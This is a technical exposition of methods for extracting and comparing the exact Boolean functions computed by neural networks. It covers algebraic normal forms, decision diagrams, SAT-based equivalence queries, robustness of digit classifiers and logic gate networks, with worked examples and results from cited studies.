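A single neuron can't compute the parity of two or more inputs, but a layer of counting neurons can. For n inputs, we use n neurons, where the kth neuron outputs 1 when at least k inputs are on. If m inputs are on, exactly m neurons output 1, so the XOR of their outputs is the parity. With 20 inputs, the ANF of the first neuron has over a million monomials, but the ANF of the XOR has only 20 because the rest cancel. A network's output can therefore have a much shorter ANF than its hidden units.

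### Decision diagrams for neurons

Decision diagrams represent single neurons much more compactly than the ANF does. Shi and colleagues use an algorithm by Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche that turns any neuron with n inputs into an OBDD with O(2^(n/2)) nodes. If the weights and threshold are integers whose absolute values add up to W, the number of nodes is also O(nW).

This works because fixing some of the inputs leaves a smaller neuron with the same weights on the other inputs and a new threshold. Two settings of the first inputs that leave the same threshold can share a node. With integer weights, there are only about 2W possible thresholds at each step. For a counting neuron, the nodes only need to record how many inputs have been on so far, so the diagram takes k(n − k + 1) nodes. The majority of 17 inputs needs 81 nodes, while its ANF has 65,535 monomials.

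Multiplying decimal weights by a power of ten and dropping the remaining digits turns them into integers, but each additional digit kept makes W about ten times larger. Shi and colleagues tested this on single neurons with 256 inputs, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones in 16-by-16-pixel images. Averaged over ten training runs, accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. With five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory.

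Keeping one or two digits of each weight seems to be enough for classifying images of digits, but it may not be enough for testing equivalence, because the diagram describes the shortened weights. If we drop all the decimals from the three-input neuron, it becomes A − C ≥ 0, which is already true when every input is 0. Shortening the weights could also make two different neurons identical. With 256 inputs there are 2^256 possible images, so high accuracy on a test set doesn't show that the shortened neuron agrees with the original on all of them.

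The order of the variables matters too. In *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023) point out that there are n! orders and that finding a good one is difficult. Their method chooses the variables as it builds the diagram, and guarantees a small diagram if the neuron's weighted sum never comes close to the threshold. But it needs the neuron's output on all 2^n inputs, and with those we could compare the truth tables directly.

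### Does a short ANF mean a function is easy to learn?

Long ANFs would matter less in practice if networks tended to learn functions with short ones. Researchers often say that networks prefer "simple" functions, but *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several competing definitions of "simple" and finds no consensus.

One common measure is sensitivity, the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For functions of 17 inputs, hand calculations give:

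| Function | ANF monomials | Terms as an OR of ANDs | OBDD nodes | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 17 | 0.0003 |
| OR | 131,071 | 17 | 17 | 0.0003 |
| Majority | 65,535 | 24,310 | 81 | 3.3 |
| Parity | 17 | 65,536 | 33 | 17 |

AND and OR suggest that ANF length is a poor guide to a neuron's complexity. Neurons computing the two functions can have the same weights and differ only in their thresholds, yet the ANF of AND has a single monomial, while the ANF of OR has every monomial except the constant.

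Experiments have also found majority easier to learn than parity. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The transformers reliably learned majority but failed on parity. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, hid the relevant bits among irrelevant ones. With 2,000 noiseless examples, both transformers and LSTMs, an older architecture, reliably learned the majority of 5 relevant bits out of 20 or 40. Parities of a few hidden bits were much harder to learn.

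Networks can still learn small parities. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that both architectures learned full parity up to about 20 bits, but that transformers struggled beyond that. Paren trained networks on the parity of half the bits in a string. With 8,000 examples, a plain multilayer network reliably learned it for strings of up to 16 bits, although it had seen only about an eighth of the possible 16-bit strings. With 80,000, it reached 22 bits.

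Some failures come from too little training. Paren's transformer was at chance on 18-bit strings after 10,000 steps with 80,000 examples, but reached 100% accuracy after 100,000 steps.

*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) explains why large parities are hard for gradient descent. A network with one hidden layer can represent the parity of s bits with only s + 1 ReLU units. But the gradient for a hidden unit's weights depends on how strongly parity correlates with whether that unit is active, and for random weights this correlation shrinks exponentially as s grows. Shoshani and Shamir prove that a noisy form of gradient descent therefore does little better than a random walk. In ordinary settings, their theorem covers only parities of hundreds of bits, so it doesn't conflict with Paren's results.

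Theory is less clear about majority. *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) proves that gradient-based training can fail to find the majority of a hidden subset of bits. The proof allows small errors in the gradients that hide which bits matter, a harder setting than ordinary training. The experiments with 5 hidden bits suggest that the result doesn't predict small cases well.

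Sensitivity predicts these results better than ANF length does, though not perfectly. Kövér and colleagues prove that for long enough inputs, almost no setting of a transformer's weights computes even x_1, because x_1 has sensitivity 1 on every input, while almost all transformers have sensitivity 0 on some inputs. At moderate lengths, their transformers learned x_1 easily.

The ANF can still be short when a function depends on few inputs, because irrelevant variables never appear in it. For example, the majority function on 5 of 20 input bits has only 15 monomials. But a trained network has this ANF only if its output is correct on all 1,048,576 inputs. A single wrong output on an input with ten ones changes 1,024 coefficients, and a test on 10,000 random inputs would miss that error about 99% of the time.

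## Two digit classifiers trained from different random seeds

Besides single neurons, Shi and colleagues trained whole networks on the 16-by-16 black-and-white images of digits. Two of these networks distinguish handwritten ones from twos. They had the same architecture but started from different random weights, and Shi and colleagues extracted the exact function that each one computes.

### From a trained network to a diagram

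The networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small neuron, called a filter, at many positions in the image. The first filter reads 3-by-3 patches of pixels, moving two pixels at a time, and produces a 7-by-7 grid of values. The second reads 2-by-2 patches of that grid, again in steps of two, and produces a 3-by-3 grid. A final neuron reads these nine values and outputs the label.

Shi and colleagues trained the networks with the sigmoid activation, a smooth version of the step, then replaced it with the step activation. The extracted function therefore describes the altered network, which can give different answers from the trained one. The effect seems to be small. Tang and colleagues used a similar design on zeros and ones from the same collection, and accuracy fell from 99.73% to 99.22% when they made the switch.

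After the switch, Shi and colleagues turned each neuron into a decision diagram, this time without shortening the weights, and connected the diagrams in the same way as the neurons. The resulting circuit represents the whole network exactly but is hard to analyse. They then converted it, gate by gate from the inputs upwards, into a sentential decision diagram (SDD), a generalisation of the OBDD. In an SDD, the parts that feed an AND share no variables, and at most one of the parts that feed an OR is 1 at a time. A computer can therefore easily count how many of the 2^256 possible images give output 1, without listing them, by multiplying counts at each AND and adding them at each OR (after allowing for variables missing from a part).

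The fast transform for the ANF would need the truth table, which is too large to compute here. The two filters do not cover the right and bottom edges of the image, so by a hand calculation only a 13-by-13 block of 169 pixels can affect the output. Even so, there are 2^169 possible monomials, or about 7 × 10^50.

Writing one ANF per layer takes far fewer coefficients. The description suggests that each layer has a single filter. If so, the first filter has 9 inputs, the second has 4 and the final neuron has 9, so three ANFs with at most 512 + 16 + 512 = 1,040 coefficients describe the whole network. Two networks with the same three ANFs are equivalent, but networks with different ANFs may be too, because hidden units can be negated, as in the XOR networks.

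### Similar accuracy, different robustness

Shi and colleagues compared the robustness of the two networks. The robustness of an image is the smallest number of pixel flips that changes the label the network gives it.

| | Net 1 | Net 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the SDD | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness, all 2^256 images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
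| Maximum robustness | 27 | 13 |

To average robustness over all images, they started with the set of images that the network labels 1. They removed every image that flipping one pixel would take out of the set, then repeated this on the remaining images. An image's robustness is the number of the round in which it is removed, and the SDD gives the number of images left after each round. The same procedure works for the other label.

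The two networks' accuracies limit how often they can disagree, a figure Shi and colleagues don't report. With only two labels, the networks disagree on an image exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Net 1 is wrong on 1.82% of the test images and Net 2 on 3.07%, so they disagree on at least 1.25% and at most 4.89%. They are therefore not equivalent, although they agree on more than 95% of the test set.

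The maximum robustness can also be used to find a disagreement. Some image has robustness 27 in Net 1, so Net 1 gives the same label to every image within 26 flips of it. No image has robustness above 13 in Net 2, so Net 2 gives both labels within 13 flips of that same image. The networks must therefore disagree on at least one image within those 13 flips. Neither network depends on the other 87 pixels, so every disagreement recurs on 2^87 images, one for each setting of those pixels.

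It is less clear how much the gap in average robustness matters. Almost all of the 2^256 possible images are random noise. Tang and colleagues argue that an average over all of them has little practical meaning, so they average over images from the dataset instead. By that measure, their ten networks ranged from 1.83 to 7.87. For the two networks of Shi and colleagues, using only test images reduces the ratio between the averages from 3.3 to 1.7.

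A large gap in robustness doesn't imply frequent disagreement either. If a network labels every image 1, no number of flips changes its answer. About 2.8 million images lie within three flips of any given image. By a standard covering argument, relabelling fewer than one image in 100,000, if they are well spread out, puts an image with the opposite label within three flips of every image. The old and new networks would agree on more than 99.999% of images but differ greatly in robustness.

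Another network from the same study shows that test accuracy is a poor guide to how a network classifies the remaining images. It told zeros from ones with 98.74% test accuracy, but in one test image of a zero, Shi and colleagues found three white pixels that are enough to make the network answer "zero", whatever the other 253 pixels are. An eighth of all possible images have those three pixels white, including one that Shi and colleagues drew to look like a one.

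### Three ways to check the difference function

To check whether two networks are equivalent, we first choose the valid inputs and name the variables the same way in both. We then form the difference function d = f XOR g and check whether it is 0 on every valid input, using the ANF, decision diagrams or a SAT solver.

If every bit string is a valid input, the two networks are equivalent exactly when their ANFs are identical. If only some are valid, let v be the function that is 1 on valid inputs and 0 on the rest, and let d be the XOR of the two ANFs. The networks are then equivalent exactly when the product v·d has no monomials after multiplying out and cancelling.

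We can compare f and g directly if their diagrams are fully reduced and arrange the variables in the same way. Building a diagram for d gives more information, because counting the inputs on which d is 1 gives the exact number of disagreements. Combining two SDDs with an AND or an OR takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. Shi and colleagues report sizes of 3,653 and 440 for their two diagrams (counting the children of each node), so one such step would take on the order of 1.6 million operations. They did not run this comparison, which would first require both SDDs to arrange the variables in the same way.

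A SAT solver needs neither a diagram nor an ANF, only a formula that describes both networks. Narodytska and colleagues wrote down the equivalence query for binarized networks, in which the weights as well as the neurons' outputs are −1 or +1. It asks for an image x and labels o1 and o2 such that

- x is a valid image,
- the first network gives x the label o1,
- the second network gives x the label o2, and
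- o1 and o2 are different.

If the solver proves that no such x exists, the networks are equivalent. Otherwise it returns an image on which they disagree. Narodytska and colleagues suggest using the query to check whether compressing a network changed its answers, or whether the order of two preprocessing steps matters.

The formula for each network is exact. Once bits replace −1 and +1, and inputs with weight −1 are negated, each hidden neuron checks whether the number of inputs that are on reaches a threshold. The network also rescales each sum by real-valued settings, but this only moves the threshold, which can be rounded without changing the function because the sum is a whole number. The formula expresses the count using variables r(i, j), which mean "at least j of the first i inputs are on". The variable r(i, j) is true if r(i−1, j) is true, or if r(i−1, j−1) is true and input i is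 on.

### How far these methods reach

Narodytska and colleagues tested their formulas only on robustness, so their results give just a rough idea of how well a solver would handle equivalence queries. Their network took 28-by-28 images of digits as input and had 500 hidden neurons, and the formulas averaged about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. When each pixel could change by at most one grey level, the solver answered the robustness query within five minutes for 180 of 200 standard digit images. When pixels could change by up to five levels and the digits had photographic backgrounds, it answered 104 of 200. An equivalence query is probably harder because it involves two networks and every valid image, instead of one network and the images close to a given one.

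Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, point out that decision diagrams are hard to build but easy to query, while a SAT formula is easy to build but can be hard to solve. They built OBDDs for binarized networks that sort digits into ten classes. Construction over the full input space took less than a second for a network with 16 inputs and one hidden layer. For a network with 36 inputs, it took about three hours and the diagram had 153 million nodes. For one with 64 inputs, it did not finish within eight hours.

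Yet Shi and colleagues represent networks with 256 inputs as SDDs with a few hundred or a few thousand nodes. The architecture probably explains this. Every first-layer neuron in Zhang and colleagues' networks receives every input, while the filters in Shi and colleagues' networks read nine pixels at a time and pass only nine values to the final neuron. The number of inputs is therefore a poor guide to whether we can extract a network's function.

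Diagrams are much easier to build for a restricted set of images. For a network with 784 inputs, Zhang and colleagues built diagrams that each cover every image within six pixel flips of a given image. Each diagram covers some 300 trillion images and took about four minutes to build on average. Two such diagrams, one for each network, would be enough to count the disagreements between two networks near a test image, although the paper doesn't compare networks in this way.

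The two methods can also work together. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier approach by Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2019), which learns a diagram for a network. A SAT solver compares the diagram with the network, and the method corrects the diagram after each disagreement, until a final query proves that the two are equivalent. This worked only for very small networks. For one with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons, learning a diagram that covered the inputs within six pixel flips of an image took 403 seconds.

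Recent studies use the same kind of query to compare a network with a translation of it. *EquivFusion* (2026) compares a program written in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, with the circuit of logic gates meant to implement it. The solver proved the two equivalent with 8-bit outputs but found a difference with 32-bit outputs, so the result depends on which output bits the comparison includes.

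*From Constraints to Causality* (2026) translates a binarized XOR network into a Petri net, a diagram of events and the conditions that trigger them. It uses a solver to confirm that the translation can't produce a wrong output on any of the four inputs, then checks that it can produce each right output. The second check is worth copying because two networks would also look equivalent if a faulty formula couldn't be satisfied by any input.

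Networks with real-valued inputs have no finite list of bit strings to search, so some verifiers instead track bounds on the difference between the two outputs, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes.

SAT solvers have kept improving. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) used AI coding agents to write a separate solver for each of 189 families of formulas, at an average cost of $37. These solvers were about five times faster than earlier competition winners, including the time to check their answers. The checking makes it safe to use a solver that nobody has inspected. If the solver reports an input on which the two networks disagree, we can run both on it. If it reports no disagreement, a small verified program can check its proof.

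Most solvers still handle XOR poorly. Green and colleagues note that the standard method can need exponentially long proofs for XOR constraints, which Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for linear equations, handles in polynomial time. Suppose two circuits compute the parity of the same 100 bits but combine them in different orders. A standard solver may have difficulty proving them equivalent, but computing the ANF from the inputs upwards never produces an expression with more than 100 terms.

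### How hard equivalence is in general

No known method for checking equivalence is fast on all networks, because the problem is coNP-complete for networks with step activations. It belongs to coNP because a single input on which two networks differ proves that they are not equivalent, and that input can be checked quickly. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in coNP.

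Shi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for robustness by starting from the problem of deciding whether an OR of ANDs is always true, and the same starting point works for equivalence. We can turn any OR of ANDs into a network with one hidden neuron for each AND and an output neuron for the OR. For example, (x AND y) OR (NOT x) OR (NOT y) becomes three hidden neurons, which fire when x + y ≥ 2, −x ≥ 0 and −y ≥ 0 respectively, and an output neuron that fires when at least one of them does. The formula is always true exactly when this network is equivalent to one that always outputs 1. A fast test for equivalence would therefore also be a fast test for whether an OR of ANDs is always true.

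This also limits what the ANF can do. Comparing two ANFs is trivial once we have them, so the difficulty must lie in finding them, even when they are short. The example formula is always true, so its ANF is the single monomial 1, but it is hard in general to discover whether a formula's ANF is 1. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can find every short ANF from the network's weights.

Until recently, researchers could use the Exponential Time Hypothesis to bound how slow the worst cases must be. It held that 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas whose clauses have three variables each, takes at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables for some constant c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an AI-generated proof, which Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The new algorithm takes 2^(O(n log log n / √log n))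 steps, times a polynomial in the size of the formula. The result also refutes SETH, a stronger version of the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports a simpler one from November.

If every AND in the construction above has three variables, checking whether the network always outputs 1 is the same as checking whether a 3-SAT formula with the same n variables has no solution. The hypothesis implied that this takes 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, which we now know is false. Fortnow cautions that other lower bounds derived from the hypothesis may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them.

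The new algorithm's guarantee is much weaker for larger networks, because translating them into 3-SAT adds variables. The formulas of Narodytska and colleagues have over a million variables for 784 pixels, and an algorithm that is subexponential in that number can easily be slower than trying all 2^784 black-and-white images. Fortnow makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem, for which the result gives nothing new. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it changes nothing in practice for 3-SAT either. P versus NP is still open, so a polynomial-time test for equivalence remains unlikely but not impossible.

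### Why the number of differing monomials is not a distance

Net 1 and Net 2 are not equivalent, but the number of differing monomials doesn't measure how different they are, as the earlier examples with the all-zeros and all-ones inputs showed. For instance, a network that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1 disagree on every input, yet they differ only in the constant term.

The number of coefficients that differ even depends on how we encode the image. Suppose two networks disagree only on the blank page. If 0 stands for white, the blank page is the all-zeros image, and all 2^256 coefficients differ. If 1 stands for white, the blank page is the all-ones image, and only one coefficient differs.

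The degree of the difference function is more informative. If it is d, the networks disagree on at least 2^(n−d) of the 2^n inputs. The difference function then contains a monomial of degree d. No other monomial contains all d of its variables, since its degree would be higher, so nothing can cancel this monomial when the other n − d variables are fixed. The resulting function of d variables is not always 0, so the networks disagree for at least one setting of them. This holds for each of the 2^(n−d) ways to fix the other variables. If the degree is 3, for example, the networks disagree on at least an eighth of all inputs. The bound 2^(n−d) is also the minimum distance of the Reed–Muller code of order d, which is built from the same polynomials.

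When the degree is high, the bound is weak. For example, if the difference function is x_1 + x_2x_3⋯x_256, its degree is 255, so the bound guarantees only two disagreements, but the networks disagree on exactly half of all images. To find the actual rate, we have to count the inputs on which the difference function is 1, or estimate the rate by sampling. We also have to decide which inputs matter, because a rate over all 2^256 images mostly measures how often the networks disagree on noise.

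## Networks built from logic gates, where extraction is exact

Shi and colleagues extracted the functions of their digit classifiers by replacing the activation function and then turning every neuron into a decision diagram. Logic gate networks don't need this conversion, because each neuron becomes a two-input logic gate after training. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues developed these networks for speed in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022). Such a network can classify over a million images per second from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, on a single processor core. Its gates and connections also define its Boolean function exactly, so we can compare two networks without approximating either.

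### From soft gates to hard gates

Each gate reads two outputs of the previous layer. These connections are chosen at random before training and stay fixed, so training determines only which of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs each gate computes. Gradient descent can't make a discrete choice, so during training each gate outputs a weighted average of all 16 functions, whose weights gradient descent adjusts.

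These averages lie between 0 and 1, so each function needs a version that accepts such numbers. *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) uses ab for AND and a + b − ab for OR, in ordinary arithmetic. Each formula is the probability that its gate outputs 1 when the inputs are independent random bits that equal 1 with probabilities a and b.

After training, each gate keeps only the function with the largest weight. This step, called hardening or discretization, leaves an ordinary logic circuit. The gates of the last layer form blocks of equal size, one for each class. A class's score is the number of gates in its block that output 1, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

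### Composing gates by substitution

Every two-input gate has an ANF of the form c_0 + c_1a + c_2b + c_3ab. Each of the four coefficients is 0 or 1, which gives 16 expressions for the 16 gates. Some typical ones are:

| Gate | ANF (+ is XOR) | Soft version (ordinary arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| a AND b | ab | ab |
| a OR b | a + b + ab | a + b − ab |
| a NAND b | 1 + ab | 1 − ab |
| a XOR b | a + b | a + b − 2ab |
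| a AND NOT b | a + ab | a − ab |

To get the ANF of a gate in the second layer, we replace a and b by the ANFs of the two gates it reads. Suppose one of these computes x1 OR x2, the other computes x2 NAND x3, and the second-layer gate is an AND. Its ANF is

(x1 + x2 + x1x2)(1 + x2x3) = x1 + x2 + x1x2 + x2x3,

because the product contains x1x2x3 twice and the two copies cancel. We can continue in this way to the last layer without ever writing down the network's full truth table.

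Each layer at most doubles the number of inputs that a gate can depend on. With three layers, an output bit depends on at most 8 inputs and its ANF has at most 256 monomials, so 300 output bits need at most 76,800 coefficients. Listing every coefficient soon becomes impractical as layers are added. Petersen and colleagues used six layers with 384,000 gates in total to reach 98.47% accuracy on MNIST. Each output bit of that network can depend on up to 64 inputs, which allows about 1.8 × 10^19 monomials.

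Networks can be much shallower if training also chooses the connections. Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, reached 98.45% accuracy on MNIST with a single layer of 8,000 gates. Each output bit depends on at most two pixels, so 32,000 coefficients describe all 8,000 bits.

### The final vote

The vote is much harder to write in ANF. Suppose there are two classes with 150 output bits each, and ties go to class 2. If we negate the bits of class 1, class 2 wins exactly when at least 150 of the 300 bits are 1. The vote is therefore a counting neuron with 300 inputs and threshold 150. By the rule for counting neurons, its ANF in terms of these bits has about 3 × 10^89 monomials. Rewriting it in terms of the network's inputs would cancel many of them, but we can't carry out the expansion to count the ones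 that remain.

We can still compare the output bits themselves. If each bit has the same ANF in both networks, the networks make the same decisions. Networks can also make the same decisions when the ANFs differ. For example, one network's block for a class might compute the two bits x1 and x2, while the other's computes (x1 AND x2) and (x1 OR x2). Both blocks always contain the same number of ones.

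Comparing scores removes this difference. We write each output bit as a polynomial with ordinary addition, like the soft versions in the table, replace x² with x wherever it appears, and add up the polynomials in each block. Both blocks in the example give x1 + x2. The scores determine the coefficients of this sum, so it is unique, like an ANF. In a three-layer network, the sum for a block of 150 bits has at most 38,400 terms.

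Equal scores guarantee equal decisions, but they aren't necessary for them. For example, if every block gains a gate that always outputs 1, all the scores change but none of the decisions do.

### Making the ANF unique on valid inputs

Many input strings may also be impossible. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, trained logic gate networks on personal data such as age and ethnicity. They encoded each number as a "thermometer", a row of bits that show which thresholds the number exceeds. If the thresholds for age are 30 and 50, x1 means "over 30" and x2 means "over 50". No valid input has x2 = 1 and x1 = 0, so x1x2 and x2 are different ANFs that agree on every valid input. For categories, they used one-hot encoding, which has one bit per possible value and sets exactly one bit to 1.

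Kresse and colleagues don't use ANF, but the equations of their encodings are enough to make it unique again. The following derivation is not in their paper.

- In a thermometer, x_ix_j = x_j whenever j is the higher threshold. In each monomial, we therefore keep only the highest bit of each thermometer.
- In a one-hot code with bits c_1, …, c_k, the product of two different bits is 0 and the XOR of all k bits is 1. We therefore replace c_k by 1 + c_1 + … + c_(k−1), and delete any monomial that contains two bits of the same code.

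Take the two thermometer bits for age and a category with three values. The functions

f = x1 + x1x2 + x2c3 and g = x1 + x2c1 + x2c2

have different ANFs. Replacing x1x2 by x2 and c3 by 1 + c1 + c2 turns f into x1 + x2 + x2 + x2c1 + x2c2. The two copies of x2 cancel, which leaves g. The functions therefore agree on every valid input.

The reduced form is always unique, by a counting argument. A thermometer with B bits has B + 1 valid settings, and after reduction it contributes one of B + 1 factors (1, x_1, …, x_B) to each monomial. A one-hot code with k bits has k valid settings and contributes one of k factors. Multiplying over all the features gives the same number, N, of possible monomials and valid inputs. There are therefore 2^N reduced forms and 2^N functions on the valid inputs, and uniqueness follows as it did for the ordinary ANF.

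Both networks must drop the same bit of each one-hot code. Which bit they drop also affects the length of the result. For example, if four categories have ten values each, the product of their four dropped bits expands to 10,000 monomials.

### What a SAT solver could prove

Kresse and colleagues used a SAT solver to handle the vote. They tested five datasets with 7 to 16 features: German Credit, Adult (about income), Law School, COMPAS (about criminal offenders), and a version of Adult with five income brackets instead of two. Their networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each, and each size was trained five times with different random seeds.

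They mainly tested fairness, by asking whether changing only a person's gender or ethnicity could change a decision that the network makes with high confidence. Here confidence is the winning class's share of all the output bits that are 1. Their formula contains two copies of the network and describes two people, x and x′. It requires that

- x and x′ are valid inputs that differ only in the sensitive feature,
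- the network's confidence on x is above a chosen level, and
- the two copies choose different classes.

A sorting network, a small circuit that moves all the ones in a block to the front, makes it possible to express the vote as a formula. After sorting, one block has at least as many ones as another if it has a 1 in every position where the other does. If the solver proves that the formula has no solution, the neural network is fair above the chosen confidence level. A binary search finds the lowest level at which this holds.

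For one of the largest COMPAS networks and one of the smallest German Credit networks, every query took less than ten seconds. With a limit of eight hours per search, the solver finished on all networks except the German Credit ones with more than 100 gates per layer, where it nearly always ran out of time. On Adult, enlarging the last layer made the search much slower, while enlarging the earlier layers had little effect, which suggests that the vote is the hard part for the solver too.

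Conventional networks seem harder to verify. Kresse and colleagues cite an earlier study of conventional networks with similar accuracy on Adult and German Credit. In that study, verification either found unfair decisions or ran out of time, and never proved a network fair. But the study didn't exclude low-confidence decisions, so perhaps few of the networks were fair.

The same formula can compare two different networks. If we replace the second copy with the other network, give both the same valid input and drop the confidence condition, we get the equivalence query that Narodytska and colleagues gave for binarized networks. Keeping the confidence condition would show only that the networks agree whenever the first is confident.

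Kresse and colleagues didn't run this comparison, and their run times may underestimate how long it would take. In their fairness queries, every gate that doesn't depend on the sensitive feature has the same value in both copies of the network. According to *ReVEAL* (2025), the solver they used, Kissat, is particularly good at exploiting small subcircuits that occur repeatedly. Two networks with different random connections would probably share fewer such subcircuits. Green and colleagues' specialised solvers solved none of the six circuit-equivalence problems in their test set.

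For some of these datasets, we may not need a solver because we could run both networks on every valid input. Adult has three numeric features with at most 20 buckets each, so they have up to 8,000 combinations. If its four categorical features had ten values each, there would be up to 80 million valid inputs. At a million inputs per second, running both networks on all of them would take less than three minutes. German Credit has four numeric features with five buckets each and 12 categorical features. If each categorical feature had four values, there would be about 10 billion valid inputs, and running both networks would take almost six hours.

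### What hardening can change

All these comparisons describe the hardened networks, which are the ones people deploy, but hardening can change what a network learned. Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, give the example of a gate with weight 0.4 on a, 0.3 on b and 0.3 on a OR b. On the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 it outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. The closest Boolean function is OR, but hardening selects a because it has the largest weight, so the extracted ANF is a instead of a + b + ab.

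They solve this by learning four numbers per gate, one for each row of the truth table, instead of 16, and rounding each to 0 or 1. In *WARP Logic Neural Networks*, Gerlach, Gerlach and colleagues (2026) also learn four numbers, but use them as coefficients of 1, u, v and uv, where u and v are −1 or 1. These are the same four products as in a gate's ANF, but with real coefficients and ordinary addition. XOR needs only the coefficient of uv, while AND needs all four. For a gate with six inputs, both methods learn 64 numbers, whereas giving each Boolean function its own weight would require about 1.8 × 10^19 weights.

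The accuracy loss from hardening depends on the task. On MNIST, Mommen and colleagues found a loss below 0.1 percentage points, and *LILogic Net* (2025) also reports a final loss below 0.1. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues found a loss of about 3% in *Mind the Gap* (2025). They reduced this loss by 98% by adding random noise to the weights during training and using only the top-ranked gate to compute each output. Rüttgers and colleagues found that the loss grows with depth when each gate has 16 weights. Gerlach, Gerlach and colleagues found larger losses for gates with more inputs.

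A small loss of accuracy doesn't show that the soft and hard networks compute nearly the same function. If hardening corrects as many mistakes as it introduces, accuracy stays the same even though some answers have changed.

*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) proves that even gates that strongly favour one function can harden badly. For example, if 1,000 gates each put weight 0.99 on "always 0" and 0.01 on "always 1", their soft outputs add up to 10. After hardening, every gate outputs 0, so the sum is 0, although setting ten of the gates to "always 1" would have kept it at 10. On CIFAR-10, one small network reached 66.4% accuracy when Gerlach fixed all its gates partway through training, compared with 64.6% when they were hardened only at the end.

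One can also train a logic gate network to imitate an ordinary neural network, as in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026). The ANF would describe the logic gate network exactly, but the original network only on inputs where the two agree.

### Learning the circuit first

MACCHIATO, the method of Ghoukasian and Kratsios, has no soft gates to harden, because it learns the logic circuit before it builds the ReLU network. It starts with a circuit that always outputs 0 and repeats these steps:

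1. Mark the training examples on which the current circuit is wrong.
2. Estimate each input's influence on these errors, using pairs of examples that differ only in that input, and select up to K inputs with the most influence.
3. Group the examples by the values of the selected inputs, and take a majority vote in each group on whether the circuit is wrong there.
4. Use the minimiser Espresso to find a short OR of ANDs that matches these votes, and XOR it with the current circuit.

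XOR is the right way to combine the parts because it flips the output exactly where the correction is 1. If the correction were 1 on every error and 0 everywhere else, the new circuit would make no errors.

The result is also easy to write in ANF. Each correction depends on at most K inputs, so it has at most 2^K monomials. With K = 6 and 20 stages, the whole circuit has at most 1,280 monomials, even if it has 20 inputs and therefore over a million possible monomials. We could therefore compare two such networks exactly.

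The translation replaces each gate with a few ReLU units. If s of a gate's inputs are on, the AND of r bits is max(0, s − r + 1), and the XOR of two bits is max(0, s) − 2·max(0, s − 1). The finished network has six layers, counting the input, and its output matches the circuit's on every bit string, though further training can change this.

Ghoukasian and Kratsios also bound how often the circuit is wrong. Suppose there are B inputs, T random examples and at most m stages, and that the errors at every stage depend on at most S inputs, where S is no more than K. If the influence estimates are accurate enough to select the right inputs, then with high probability the error rate is at most

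C·√(m(2^S + S·ln(eB/S) + ln(m/δ)) / T),

where C is an unspecified constant and δ is a chosen probability of failure. The proof uses fresh examples at each stage, while the actual algorithm reuses them.

The conditions are restrictive because they require the target to depend on at most S inputs, so one correct stage would be enough to learn it. This follows because the circuit always outputs 0 before the first correction, which makes its errors identical to the target function. The bound is also loose. For 15 inputs, S = 8, 20 stages and 1,000 examples, it is about 2.3 even if C is 1 and δ is 0.05, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The measured error in this setting was 0.7%. A more general theorem in the paper covers cases where the selected inputs are insufficient, but it adds the resulting error to the bound.

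In the experiments, the targets were random functions of a few relevant inputs. Ghoukasian and Kratsios compared MACCHIATO with ReLU networks of the same depth and width trained in the usual way. These are six of their 11 settings:

| Relevant inputs | Examples | K | MACCHIATO accuracy | Trained ReLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 1,000 | 8 | 99.3% | 72.7% |
| 8 of 12 | 500 | 6 | 79.8% | 72.1% |
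| 15 of 20 | 32,768 | 10 | 60.6% | 57.7% |
| 8 of 15 | 4,000 | 6 | 83.8% | 100.0% |
| 8 of 23 | 4,000 | 6 | 60.7% | 93.2% |
| 8 of 20 | all 1,048,576 | 6 | 91.8% | 100.0% |

The trained networks were more accurate in seven of the 11 settings. MACCHIATO did best when K was large enough to include every relevant input, but a user wouldn't normally know in advance how large that is. It did badly with 23 inputs, probably because it had almost no data for estimating influence. On average, 4,000 random examples contain only about one pair that differs only in a given input.

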